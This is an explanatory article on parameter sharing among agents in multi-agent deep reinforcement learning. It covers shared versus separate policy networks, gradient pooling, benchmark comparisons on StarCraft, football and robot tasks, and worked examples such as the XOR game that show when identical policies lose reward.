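# Parameter sharing among agents in multi-agent deep reinforcement learning: individual differences, training oscillation and collective error

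## What the agents share and how a shared network is trained

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several decision-makers, called agents, learn by trial and error in a common environment. Each agent acts on a policy, a rule that turns what it observes into probabilities over its possible actions. In deep multi-agent reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights. A designer with ten agents can train a separate network for each or use parameter sharing, which means training one network for all ten or at least keeping some weights common to several agents.

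Parameter sharing takes little compute and often speeds learning. Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021) remarked in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* that it is so routine that many papers treat it as a detail of the code. But shared weights can keep agents from taking different roles. Every update also changes all the agents at once, and any fault in the weights affects them all.

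### A team on a grid

*Cooperative Multi-Agent Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer, 2017) uses a pursuit game in which eight pursuers chase 30 randomly moving evaders on a 16 by 16 grid. At each step, a pursuer stays put or moves one cell north, south, east or west. It sees only the pursuers, evaders and obstacles within a limited range. An evader is caught when pursuers stand on all four sides of it. A capture earns a reward of 5, and encountering an evader earns 0.01 to make exploration easier.

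The standard formal model for such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. As Amato (2024) defines it in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, it consists of a set of agents, a set of states, the actions and observations open to each agent, the probabilities of the next state and the next observations, and a single reward function. The reward depends on the state and on the joint action, meaning the actions of all agents together, and every agent receives the same amount. The return is the sum of rewards over time,

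$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With the value of 0.99 that Gupta and colleagues chose, a capture ten steps away adds about 4.5 to the return instead of 5. Training looks for the joint policy, the policies of all agents taken together, with the highest expected return $J$.

Each agent draws its action from its own policy, using only its own observation. The probability of a joint action is therefore a product:

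$$\pi(a_1,\dots,a_n \mid o_1,\dots,o_n) = \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i).$$

If the network has memory, $o_i$ here can stand for the agent's whole history of observations. Amato warns that policies based only on the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies that also use earlier ones. Memory also matters for sharing, because two pursuers with the same current observation but different histories give the shared network different inputs.

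When eight pursuers have five moves each, a shared policy network has five outputs and runs once for each pursuer, using only that pursuer's observation. A central controller reads all eight observations and picks one of $5^8$, or 390,625, joint actions. It can use 40 outputs, five per pursuer, instead of one for each joint action, but it still needs all eight observations.

### From rewards to changes in the weights

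The value of a situation is the expected return from that point on under the current policy. The advantage of an action is how much its expected return exceeds that value. Suppose a pursuer goes north half the time and stays put half the time, with an expected return of 4 after going north and 2 after staying. The value is the average, 3, so going north has an advantage of +1 and staying has an advantage of −1.

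Policy-gradient methods raise the probability of actions with positive advantage and lower the others. For one agent with weights $\psi_i$, the direction of change is

$$g_i = \mathbb{E}\big[A_i \, \nabla_{\psi_i} \log \pi_{\psi_i}(a_i \mid o_i)\big],$$

which the learner estimates from sampled play. The gradient of the log-probability is the change in the weights that makes the sampled action likelier. The advantage $A_i$ sets the size and sign of the push.

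Large steps are risky, since the samples describe the old policy and say little about a very different one. A trust region limits how far the policy may move in one update. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) does this with an explicit cap on the average divergence between the old and new action probabilities. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a cheaper substitute. It takes the ratio $\rho$ of an action's new probability to its old one and maximises

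$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and an old probability of 0.5, this objective stops improving once a good action's probability rises above 0.6 or a bad action's falls below 0.4. Updates from other samples change the same weights, so they can still move the probability past these limits.

Training mostly takes place in a simulator, where the learner has access to more information than any agent will have later. A second network, the critic, can estimate values from the full state or from all agents' observations and actions, while each agent's policy network (the actor) uses only that agent's own observation. After training, the agents act without the critic. This is called centralised training with decentralised execution, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the dominant approach to cooperative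 tasks. However, according to Amato, central and separate critics give the same expected policy gradient under mild assumptions and often perform alike. Parameter sharing is itself a form of centralised training, because one learner must receive the experience of all agents.

### Why the ground moves

Agents that learn together face non-stationarity, meaning that each agent's environment keeps changing because the others are learning. Suppose two robots each receive a reward of 1 if they pick the same corridor and 0 otherwise. While robot B goes left nine times in ten, robot A's expected reward for going left is 0.9. A few updates later, B goes left only one time in ten, and A's expected reward for the same move is 0.1, even though the building hasn't changed.

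Single-agent algorithms do not account for teammates whose behaviour changes as they learn. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) add in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* that an agent may also be rewarded for something a teammate did out of its sight, and so learn to repeat an irrelevant action. Changing teammates are a particular problem for methods that store and replay old experience, because that experience was collected when the teammates behaved differently. Gupta and colleagues suspected this was why deep Q-learning, which replays stored experience, did worse than their policy-gradient method on pursuit, but they left closer investigation to future work.

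*Parameter Sharing is Surprisingly Useful for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes information that "rings" between learning agents, as each has to relearn what the others do. In a mathematical model of this process, more centralised training reduces the delay this causes. Full parameter sharing is the extreme case of centralisation. Teammates still change during training, but they all change together, by the same step.

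### Full sharing, separate networks and the range between

Under full sharing, all agents use and update one set of weights $\theta$, so $\pi_i = \pi_\theta$ for every agent $i$. Two agents with the same observation (and the same past, if the network has a memory) have the same action probabilities. Agents can still act differently, because each samples its own action and they usually observe different things. If two agents swap histories, their action probabilities swap too, a property Sunehag and colleagues call agent invariance. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the plain form of full sharing, with one value network for a whole population whose members differ only in what they observe.

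A designer can add an agent label, an input that tells the network which agent it is acting for. The label is usually a one-hot vector, which is all zeros except for a single 1, so pursuer 3 of 8 would append (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) to its observation. The network can then hold a different policy for each label. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) proved in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a single labelled policy can represent any set of individual ones, but this does not guarantee that training will find them. The label remains standard practice. For example, *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* (2026) uses one network with a one-hot vehicle index to control all its simulated vehicles. The paper acknowledges that this might reduce performance somewhat, but reports no such loss in its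 simulations.

With separate networks, each agent has its own weights $\psi_i$, and no gradient passes between agents. The literature often follows Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues in abbreviating full sharing as FuPS, full sharing with a label as FuPS+id, and separate networks as NoPS. In one of their experiments a network had about 18,000 weights, so ten agents with separate networks would need about 180,000.

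Partial sharing covers everything in between, and the two basic ways to do it are by agent and by layer. Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues illustrate sharing by agent with a restaurant run by robots, where the cooks share one network and the waiters share another, so that each cook doesn't have to learn to chop separately. For sharing by layer, a 2016 design by Hausknecht, reproduced in *Decentralized Deep Reinforcement Learning for Network Level Traffic Signal Control* (2020), gives two agents some layers in common and keeps the rest separate. The same range of choices now exists for teams of language models. *UnityMAS-O* (2026) lets a designer assign all roles to one model, related roles to a common model, or each role to its own model.

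### The shared update and the separate update

The rule for training a shared network follows from the product formula for the joint policy. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so when every factor contains the same $\theta$, the gradient is a sum over agents as well:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i(\theta), \qquad g_i(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)\big].$$

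With step size $\alpha$, the two updates are

$$\text{shared:}\quad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i(\theta) \qquad\qquad \text{separate:}\quad \psi_i \leftarrow \psi_i + \alpha\, g_i(\psi_i)\ \text{ for each } i.$$

If all agents receive one joint reward, $A_i$ is the same joint advantage for each of them. Some papers use an average instead of the sum, including *Parameter Sharing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chu and Ye, 2017). The two differ by a factor of $n$, which the step size can absorb. In code, the sum is often not written explicitly, because the program puts all agents' experience into one batch and takes an ordinary single-agent step on it.

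A network with a single weight $\theta$ is enough to show the difference. Suppose two pursuers have the same observation, and each goes north with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, which is 0.5 at $\theta = 0$. Each has its own reward, so their advantages can differ even if both go north. The gradient of the log-probability of north is 0.5 at $\theta = 0$, so an advantage of +1 contributes 0.5 and an advantage of +0.6 contributes 0.3. The table gives the probability of going north after both pursuers go north and one update is made with a step size of 1.

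| Advantages of the two moves | Shared weight, both pursuers | Separate weights, pursuer 1 | Separate weights, pursuer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and +0.6 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| +1 and −0.6 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

When the two experiences agree, each pursuer benefits from the other's sample, and its policy changes more than it would alone. Pursuer 2 becomes more likely to repeat a move that went badly for it if the experiences disagree. Adding an agent label to the network's input means the two gradients can fall on partly different weights, but it doesn't change the formula.

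### Experience, rewards and critics

Agents can learn from one another's data without sharing any weights. Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020) introduced such a method in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent trains its own network on its own experience and that of every other agent. Because data from another agent $k$ come from a different policy, agent $i$ weights each of those samples by its own probability of taking the action divided by agent $k$'s. If agent $k$ took an action with probability 0.2 and agent $i$'s network gives it 0.4, the sample gets a weight of 2. Under full sharing the ratio is always 1, because all the data come from the same policy.

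In the hardest simulated warehouse task, separate networks that shared experience ended with returns about 70% higher than separate networks that did not, and about 160% higher than one shared network. The shared network also trained on every agent's data, so access to data evidently does not explain its lower returns. However, the comparison puts the shared network at a disadvantage, because tuning took so much computation that the experimenters tuned settings only for the separate networks without shared experience and used those settings for the other two methods.

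A shared reward is a property of the task, so agents that receive one can still have separate networks. Agents that share a network can also learn from individual rewards. Gupta and colleagues trained their shared pursuit policy faster with local rewards, which go only to the agents involved in a capture, but still evaluated it by the team's total reward.

Agents can share a critic without sharing a policy, because the critic supplies the advantage estimates and each actor can still have its own weights. Chu and Ye proposed the reverse, a shared actor with a separate critic for each agent, for tasks where the agents' rewards differ. Reports of experiments can make it unclear which networks are shared. MAPPO, a widely used method that combines PPO with a central critic, does not require the agents to share an actor. But in the main results of *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative,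 Multi-Agent Games* (2021), all agents share both the policy network and the value network, so a comparison with "MAPPO" is often a comparison with full sharing.

### Where the practice came from

Sharing policies among learning agents is older than deep learning. Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied hunters that chased randomly moving prey on a small grid and learned action values without a neural network. In one version, two hunters used and updated the same policy. In others, they averaged their policies at intervals or passed each other the record of every successful hunt. All of these pairs learned faster than independent hunters, and all eventually reached the same level of performance. Tan found no conclusive evidence that any one form of cooperation beat the others, and ended by asking whether agents of the same kind can learn to divide a job and specialise,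 which is still partly an open question.

Gupta and colleagues and Chu and Ye independently brought full sharing to deep networks in 2017. Gupta and colleagues combined it with TRPO and included the agent's index in the network's input, as Foerster and colleagues had done a year earlier. Chu and Ye started from MADDPG, which gives every agent its own actor and critic, and objected that its number of weights grows with the square of the number of agents. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017), which introduced MADDPG, stated that sharing policy weights requires agents with the same capabilities. Terry and colleagues later relaxed that condition by combining agent labels with padding, which lengthens shorter observation and action vectors so that one network fits all agents.

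### The test environments

Most of the evidence on sharing comes from a handful of simulated tasks.

- In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), each agent controls one unit in a battle against the video game's built-in opponent. Some maps mix unit types: MMM2 has seven marines, two marauders and a medivac, which heals its allies and does not attack.
- In Google Research Football, the agents play as members of one side in a simulated football match.
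- In the coloured warehouse, robots that see only the 3 by 3 cells around them fetch requested shelves, and a robot earns a reward only for delivering a shelf of its own colour.
- In Blind-particle Spread, each agent must reach the landmark of its own colour but cannot see what colour it has, so an unlabelled shared network has no way to tell where to send it.
- Multi-Agent MuJoCo divides the joints of one simulated robot body among several agents, which have to move it together. Chu and Ye's Multi-Ant, in which every leg is an agent, works on the same principle.

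## Why sharing can speed learning

A shared network trains each weight on more data than separate networks do, and it has fewer weights to train. A reward that one agent finds by chance changes every agent's policy. If the task rewards agents for behaving alike, a common policy also helps because the agents tend to behave alike from the start. Most experiments measure only the combined effect of these causes, so it helps to work out what each could contribute.

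### More data for each weight

Mavroudis, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications*, point out that sharing parameters multiplies the size of the training batch by the number of matching agents. They expect this to make training shorter and more stable when agents interact in simple ways.

How much the extra data helps depends on how similar the agents' experiences are. Suppose that each of $n$ agents produces a gradient estimate $\hat g_i$ with the same expected value and the same variance $s^2$, and that any two estimates have correlation $r$. (A gradient has one component per weight, and the calculation applies to each component.) The variance of their mean combines $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances:

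$$\text{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat g_i\Big) = \frac{n s^2 + n(n-1)\,r s^2}{n^2} = \frac{s^2\,[1+(n-1)r]}{n}.$$

With ten agents and no correlation, the variance falls to $0.10s^2$, and a separate network would need ten times as many episodes for an equally precise estimate. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to $0.55s^2$, which a separate network could match with 1.8 times as many episodes. With the same correlation, a hundred agents would reduce the variance only to $0.505s^2$, and no number of agents would reduce it below $0.5s^2$.

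The correlation arises because agents in the same episode face the same map, opponents and random events. If half the variance in their gradients comes from these shared conditions, $r$ is 0.5, and adding more agents doesn't reduce that half. Averaging over more episodes does, whether the agents share a network or have separate ones. This is one reason to run several copies of the environment at once, and Christianos and colleagues ran eight.

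The calculation also assumes that all agents need the same change to their weights. Suppose the change one agent needs differs from the team's average by $d$. With ten uncorrelated agents, the pooled estimate has an expected squared error of $0.10s^2 + d^2$ for that agent, against $s^2$ for an estimate from its own data. Pooling gives the better estimate if $d$ is less than about $0.95s$. Larger batches reduce $s$ but not $d$, so pooling helps most when data are scarce or noisy and can make the estimate worse when data are plentiful.

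Agents can get the extra data without sharing weights if their separate networks learn from one another's experience, as in the warehouse. *Comparative Study of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Algorithms in Parameterized Action Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar arrangement, in which all agents learn from a common store of experience but each keeps its own actor and critic. This takes more computation than sharing weights. If ten networks each train on the experience of ten agents, together they process ten times as much data as one shared network would.

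### Fewer weights

There is weak theoretical support for the idea that cutting a team's weights to a tenth by sharing them greatly reduces the number of samples it needs. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) relates the number of samples to the effective dimension of the team's policies, a measure of how much freedom training has to vary them. Sharing can reduce that dimension, but in this analysis the reduction changes only constant factors. When the agents' subtasks are independent, the leading term depends on the agent with the largest dimension, not on the sum over all agents, so ten networks of equal size would not need ten times as many episodes as one.

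The saving in computer time is easier to see. Christianos and colleagues measured the median time per training step. In Blind-particle Spread with 30 agents, sharing networks within groups took roughly half as long as training 30 separate ones, and full sharing was faster still. With 200 agents, they could not run separate networks at all. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment*, also found that separate networks took considerably longer to train, and therefore judged them less suitable for large-scale training. These savings are separate from any saving in experience, because a shared network can take less time per step even if it needs just as many steps.

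### A reward that one agent finds

Averaging makes a noisy signal clearer, but some tasks give almost no signal to begin with. Suppose that an untrained robot has a 1% chance of delivering a shelf in any episode. Ten robots with separate networks each wait 100 episodes on average for a first success, and the last of them waits about 290. If the ten share a network, the first success comes after about 10 episodes on average, and the update makes all of them more likely to repeat it. (If the update averages over agents instead of summing, that success counts for a tenth as much, unless a larger step size compensates.)

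The coloured warehouse has this kind of reward because a successful delivery earns 1 and the steps before it earn nothing. Christianos and colleagues trained teams of 4, 8 and 16 robots, with two colours in each team. The table gives each team's best total return, averaged over runs.

| Robots | Separate networks | Full sharing | Full sharing with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.93 | 0.57 | 2.42 |
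| 8 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 10.35 |
| 16 | 0.33 | 1.03 | 21.30 |

Sixteen robots with separate networks delivered a total of about one shelf every three episodes, while 16 robots using the labelled shared network delivered more than 21 per episode. Christianos and colleagues suggest that sharing combined the few rewards the robots received, which gave the optimiser a useful direction. The results fit that explanation, since the labelled network's advantage appeared only in the larger teams, where more robots were searching.

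However, the unlabelled network learned almost nothing, although it also trained on every robot's rewards. A robot's observation does not include its own colour, so without a label the network cannot determine which shelves will earn a reward. Pooling discoveries helped only when the network could also distinguish the robots. Even then, results with 16 robots varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 15.13, almost three-quarters of the mean.

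### Agents that need to behave alike

Some tasks reward agents for doing the same thing, as when the two robots have to pick the same corridor. If both go left with probability 0.5, they match half the time, whether or not they share a network. If they share a policy that comes to favour left with probability 0.7, they match with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. Separate policies may come to favour opposite sides, and if one robot goes left with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, they match with probability only 0.42. Robots that share a policy always have the same preference, so they never have to unlearn opposite ones.

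On the StarCraft map MMM2, Christianos and colleagues measured a return of 72 with separate networks, 129 with full sharing and 168 with full sharing and labels. They had expected little from full sharing on a team with three unit types, and they made sure that the observations did not reveal which agent was which. They hypothesised that the map requires very similar behaviour, such as all units firing at the same enemy. They also suggested that sharing may help when agents receive a joint reward and it is hard to tell which of them earned it, but they did not test either idea separately.

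### StarCraft and football

*Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) compared the same three arrangements on ten StarCraft maps, using PPO. The table gives the median percentage of battles won over six runs. The map names give the number of units on each side. In "5m vs 6m", for example, five marines fight six.

| Map | Separate networks | Full sharing | Full sharing with labels |
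|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s5z | 99.1 | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| 2s3z | 99.1 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| 3s vs 5z | 93.8 | 96.7 | 100.0 |
| 3s5z | 80.4 | 95.2 | 96.9 |
| 3s5z vs 3s6z | 37.8 | 42.3 | 84.4 |
| 5m vs 6m | 44.4 | 35.3 | 89.1 |
| 6h vs 8z | 11.4 | 79.9 | 88.3 |
| 10m vs 11m | 78.4 | 86.5 | 96.9 |
| corridor | 82.2 | 92.6 | 100.0 |
| MMM2 | 13.0 | 92.3 | 90.6 |

The gap is again largest on MMM2, where separate networks reach 13.0% and full sharing reaches 92.3%. This time the label made no clear difference, possibly because StarCraft observations can reveal a unit's type or identity, which Christianos and colleagues had taken care to prevent.

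Fu and colleagues attribute the poor results of separate networks to model size, and note that each network also has less data to learn from. They say the problem arises on maps with many agents, but their table fits this only loosely. Separate networks trailed full sharing by 8 points with ten marines on 10m vs 11m, and by 68 points with only six units on 6h vs 8z. The separate agents also had their own critics as well as their own policies, so some of the gap may come from critics that learned poor value estimates from too little data.

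In football, the same research group found no such advantage for sharing. They compared separate networks with labelled sharing on six short practice scenarios and did not test full sharing without labels.

| Scenario | Separate networks | Full sharing with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Three against one with keeper | 90.2 | 90.7 |
| Counterattack, easy | 92.4 | 79.5 |
| Counterattack, hard | 67.8 | 68.2 |
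| Corner | 21.6 | 27.3 |
| Pass and shoot | 53.3 | 43.4 |
| Run, pass and shoot | 78.8 | 66.6 |

Separate networks won 10 to 13 percentage points more often in three scenarios, did about as well in two and fell behind only on corners. The football players received individual rewards for scoring and for moving the ball forward, so each network got a clearer signal about its own player than a joint reward would give. This fits the idea that sharing helps agents learn from joint rewards, although football differs from StarCraft in many other ways. Fu and colleagues recommend always giving the policy some information about which agent it is acting for, and trying separate networks when the team is small.

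Song and colleagues repeated the football comparison a year later, averaging over five policy-based algorithms and giving each arrangement the same number of environment steps. Separate networks did slightly better in some scenarios but worse on counterattacks, including the easy counterattack, where they had led by 13 points in 2022. The two groups used different observations and rules for ending an episode, so the football results do not show a stable advantage for either arrangement. Song and colleagues chose sharing for full matches because a single training run with eleven players a side took about 12 hours on a large server.

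### More recent comparisons

By 2023 many algorithms were getting near-perfect results on the original StarCraft maps, so those maps are a weak guide to other tasks. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, examined 18 tasks in which agents control robot hands, drones, traffic or power-grid voltage. They trained three algorithms and changed one setting at a time. Parameter sharing often lowered performance, both under normal conditions and when the researchers disturbed the agents.

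This contradicted the common view that sharing is a key part of MAPPO, so they checked it on three older benchmarks, running MAPPO five times per setting. Higher scores are better in the results below, but scores are not comparable between tasks.

| Benchmark and task | Separate networks | Parameter sharing |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 3m | 11.58 | 18.62 |
| StarCraft, 2s3z | 25.21 | 28.74 |
| Particle environment, Speaker-Listener | −11.40 | −11.48 |
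| Particle environment, Spread | −27.25 | −27.56 |
| Multi-Agent MuJoCo, Ant | 17,261 | 12,256 |
| Multi-Agent MuJoCo, HalfCheetah | 28,280 | 19,273 |

Sharing helped in StarCraft and made little difference in the particle environment, where agents move around a plane. On the two simulated robot bodies, separate networks scored 41% and 47% higher than shared ones. Li and colleagues attribute this to the diversity of the joints that the agents control. A common reward can't fully explain when sharing helps, because the agents moving one body also pursue a common reward and still did worse with sharing.

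They advise sharing parameters among homogeneous agents but not among heterogeneous ones. It is hard to decide which agents count as homogeneous. They list traffic control among the tasks where agents need distinct strategies, but elsewhere they call the traffic agents homogeneous and report that sharing works well for them. Two traffic lights can have the same inputs and possible actions but stand at junctions that need different timing.

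### When full sharing costs nothing

Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Communication-Efficient Actor-Critic Methods for Homogeneous Markov Games*, gave the term a precise meaning. Their definition of a homogeneous game has three conditions:

1. All agents have the same possible actions, and the state of the game consists of one local state per agent, such as its position and velocity, drawn from the same set for all.
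2. Exchanging agents changes nothing except their names. If two agents swap local states and actions, the game develops as before and their rewards swap too.
3. Each agent observes the full state from its own point of view, and two agents that swap local states also swap observations.

Chen and colleagues proved that in such a game the best common policy earns as much as the best set of separate ones:

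$$\max_{\pi_1=\dots=\pi_n} J(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n) = \max_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n} J(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n).$$

The proof works by swapping two agents. Suppose one pursuer is north of an evader and another is west of it, and the best plan moves the northern pursuer south and the western one east. If the two pursuers trade places, the situation is the same apart from their names, so the same plan is still best with their roles exchanged. A pursuer's best action therefore depends on its position, not its identity, and since its observation includes its position, both pursuers can use the same policy.

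The argument fails if two agents have the same local state, because exchanging them changes nothing and a shared policy must give both the same action probabilities. For example, a game with a single state in which two agents earn 1 if they choose different actions and 0 otherwise satisfies all three conditions as written. But if a shared policy chooses the first action with probability $\alpha$, its expected reward is $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which Fu and colleagues note is never more than 0.5. Separate policies can earn 1. The theorem therefore also needs the agents' local states to differ. Physical agents usually meet this condition, since two robots cannot stand in the same place.

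The equality applies to the best possible policies, which training may not find. Chen and colleagues ran a small experiment on learning speed with 10 and 50 agents in a simple homogeneous game. Replacing every agent's policy weights with the team's average after each update made learning slightly faster than keeping the weights separate.

Many tasks meet the definition if the agents can observe everything. Chen and colleagues list navigation by identical agents, surveillance by identical drones, team sports without the goalkeeper, and StarCraft maps with a single unit type. They exclude StarCraft maps with mixed units, such as MMM2, and note that Multi-Agent MuJoCo can fall outside the definition because the parts of a robot differ.

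The experiments do not follow this division closely. Full sharing beat separate networks by its widest margin on MMM2, where the theorem gives no guarantee. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and a network that can recognise a medivac from its observation can learn to treat it differently. On 5m vs 6m, where all five agents are marines, adding labels to a shared network raised its win rate from 35.3% to 89.1%. The third condition does not hold there because marines see only part of the battlefield. Even identical units can therefore benefit from labels that distinguish them.

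## Loss of individual differences: what identical policies cannot do

Under full sharing without an agent label, every agent has the same policy. The team loses nothing if one rule is enough for everyone, as it can be in the pursuit game, where pursuers in different places see different things. Other tasks need more than one rule, and some of these tasks are small enough to work out by hand.

### Same weights, same policy, same behaviour

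Having the same weights, having the same policy and taking the same actions are three different things. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) defines two policies as different if their action probabilities differ for even one observation.

Comparing weights is a poor way to find out whether agents differ, because agents with different weights can still have the same policy. In *System Neural Diversity*, Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023) trained four agents with separate networks to move to goals on a plane. When all four had the same goal, the networks learned almost the same policy, although no two had the same weights.

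Agents with the same policy can also behave differently. In another of these simulations, two identical robots carry a rod through a gap in a wall, and the rod has a weight fixed off-centre. The weight affects the two robots' movements differently, so a shared network could infer from its observations which end of the rod each robot was carrying. It earned as much reward as separate networks. But the inference was fragile, and the shared policy lost more of its performance than the separate ones when the researchers added noise to the observations after training.

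In a similar task, one robot was larger than the other, and the wall had a large gap and a small one. The observations included neither the robots' sizes nor the gaps', so a shared policy had no information from which to infer which gap each robot should take. Robots with a shared policy never got through the wall, while robots with separate networks learned which gap to take.

### The XOR game

In the smallest game where identical policies fail, two agents earn 1 for choosing different actions and 0 otherwise. This game is the exception to Chen and colleagues' theorem. Fu and colleagues call it the XOR game, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

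If two agents share a policy that chooses the first action with probability $a$, they can choose different actions in two ways, each with probability $a(1-a)$, so the expected reward is $2a(1-a)$. The reward reaches its maximum of 0.5 at $a = 0.5$, where its slope, $2-4a$, is zero. More data or a larger network cannot raise this limit, because it applies to every policy the two agents could share.

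With separate policies, the agents choose the first action with probabilities $a$ and $b$, and the expected reward is

$$J(a,b) = a(1-b) + (1-a)b.$$

This equals 1 when one agent always takes the first action and the other always takes the second. Training tends to move the agents towards such a solution. The slope for the first agent is $1-2b$, so if $b$ is 0.4, the first agent gains by raising $a$. Once $a$ is above 0.5, the second agent gains by lowering $b$, so a small difference between the agents grows. If both start at exactly 0.5, the slopes are zero, but randomness in sampled play soon moves them off that point. Fu and colleagues proved that policy-gradient training of separate policies can reach an optimum. Which of the two optima it reaches can depend on the starting weights.

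Under full sharing, the same kind of training removes any preference for one action. At $a = 0.7$ the reward is 0.42, and the gradient lowers $a$ until both agents choose each of the two actions with equal probability.

### Larger teams

The loss can be much greater with more agents. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider an even number of agents $n$, each of which chooses 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the first half of the agents all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the other way round. Every other joint action earns 0. Separate policies can earn 1 by fixing each agent's choice. If a shared policy chooses 0 with probability $\theta$, each of the two successful joint actions has probability $\theta^{n/2}(1-\theta)^{n/2}$, so the expected reward is

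$$J(\theta) = 2\,\theta^{n/2}(1-\theta)^{n/2}.$$

The product $\theta(1-\theta)$ is largest at $\theta = 0.5$, and the ratio of the best shared reward to the best possible reward is therefore

$$\frac{J^*_{\text{share}}}{J^*} = \frac{2}{2^n}.$$

With two agents, this is the XOR game again. With ten, only two of the 1,024 joint actions earn a reward, and the best shared policy earns about 0.002.

How fast the reward falls depends on which joint actions the game rewards. In Kuba and colleagues' game, particular agents have to be in the same half. A more lenient game could reward any even split, regardless of which agents are on each side. Fu and colleagues describe a permutation game, in which $n$ agents have $n$ actions each and earn 1 only if no two choose the same one. With four agents, 24 of the 256 joint actions succeed. In all three games, the best shared policy chooses uniformly at random,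 while separate policies can always earn 1. The table gives the best expected reward under a shared policy.

| Agents | Two fixed halves | Any even split | All actions different |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.094 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.246 | 0.0004 |

With ten agents, a shared policy succeeds about a quarter of the time if any even split counts as success, and about once in 500 attempts if the halves are fixed. Much of the exponential loss in Kuba and colleagues' result therefore comes from a reward that depends on the agents' identities, which the policy has no information about. A job that needs five agents in each of two roles, no matter which five, is closer to the middle column.

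Kuba and colleagues looked for the same effect in Multi-Agent MuJoCo, using one task with two agents and one with six. When the agents shared weights, the researchers' trust-region method converged to worse policies, and the shortfall was greater with six agents. They take this as support for the proposition, but it is indirect support, because agents that control different joints also observe different things, a case the proposition excludes. Sharing also broke an assumption behind the method's guarantee of steady improvement and added variance to training, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the shortfall came from identical policies.

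### What the agents can see and remember

These proofs apply to a single decision by agents with no labels, no memory and identical observations. Relaxing these assumptions can remove most or all of the loss.

If each agent observes whether it is on the left or the right before playing the XOR game, a shared policy can choose the first action on the left and the second on the right, earning 1 every time. The observations have to differ reliably. If each agent instead sees only its own coin toss, the two choices are still independent and each agent takes the first action with the same overall probability $a$, so the limit of 0.5 remains.

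Fu and colleagues also built a version of the game that takes place over time. Two agents start at opposite ends of a narrow bridge, and each has to reach the other's starting point. They cannot occupy the same cell or swap places, so one has to step aside. At every step, each agent receives a penalty proportional to its distance from its goal. Separate networks and a shared network with labels both reached the best possible score, −0.48, while a shared policy without labels scored −0.64. The loss was smaller than in the XOR game, probably because agents that block each other at first can try again.

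Repetition helps even more if the agents can remember what happened. Suppose the two agents play the XOR game for ten rounds. Without memory, the best shared policy earns 0.5 per round, or 5 in total. Now let each agent remember its own last action and whether that action earned a reward, and let both follow the same rule:

1. If the last round earned nothing, or there was no last round, choose at random.
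2. If the last round earned 1, repeat the same action.

The agents differ for the first time in round 1 with probability one half, in round 2 with probability one quarter, and so on. Once they have differed, they earn 1 in every remaining round. The probability of earning a reward in round $t$ is therefore $1 - 2^{-t}$, and the expected total is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{10}\big(1-2^{-t}\big) = 9 + 2^{-10} \approx 9.$$

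Having the same policy then lowers the score by about one point, no matter how many rounds follow. The agents still have identical policies, but chance has given them different memories.

Agents that remember only their own actions can earn at most 0.5 per round, the same as without memory. If they never learn whether they differed, no information passes between them, so their choices in any round are independent, with the same probabilities for each agent.

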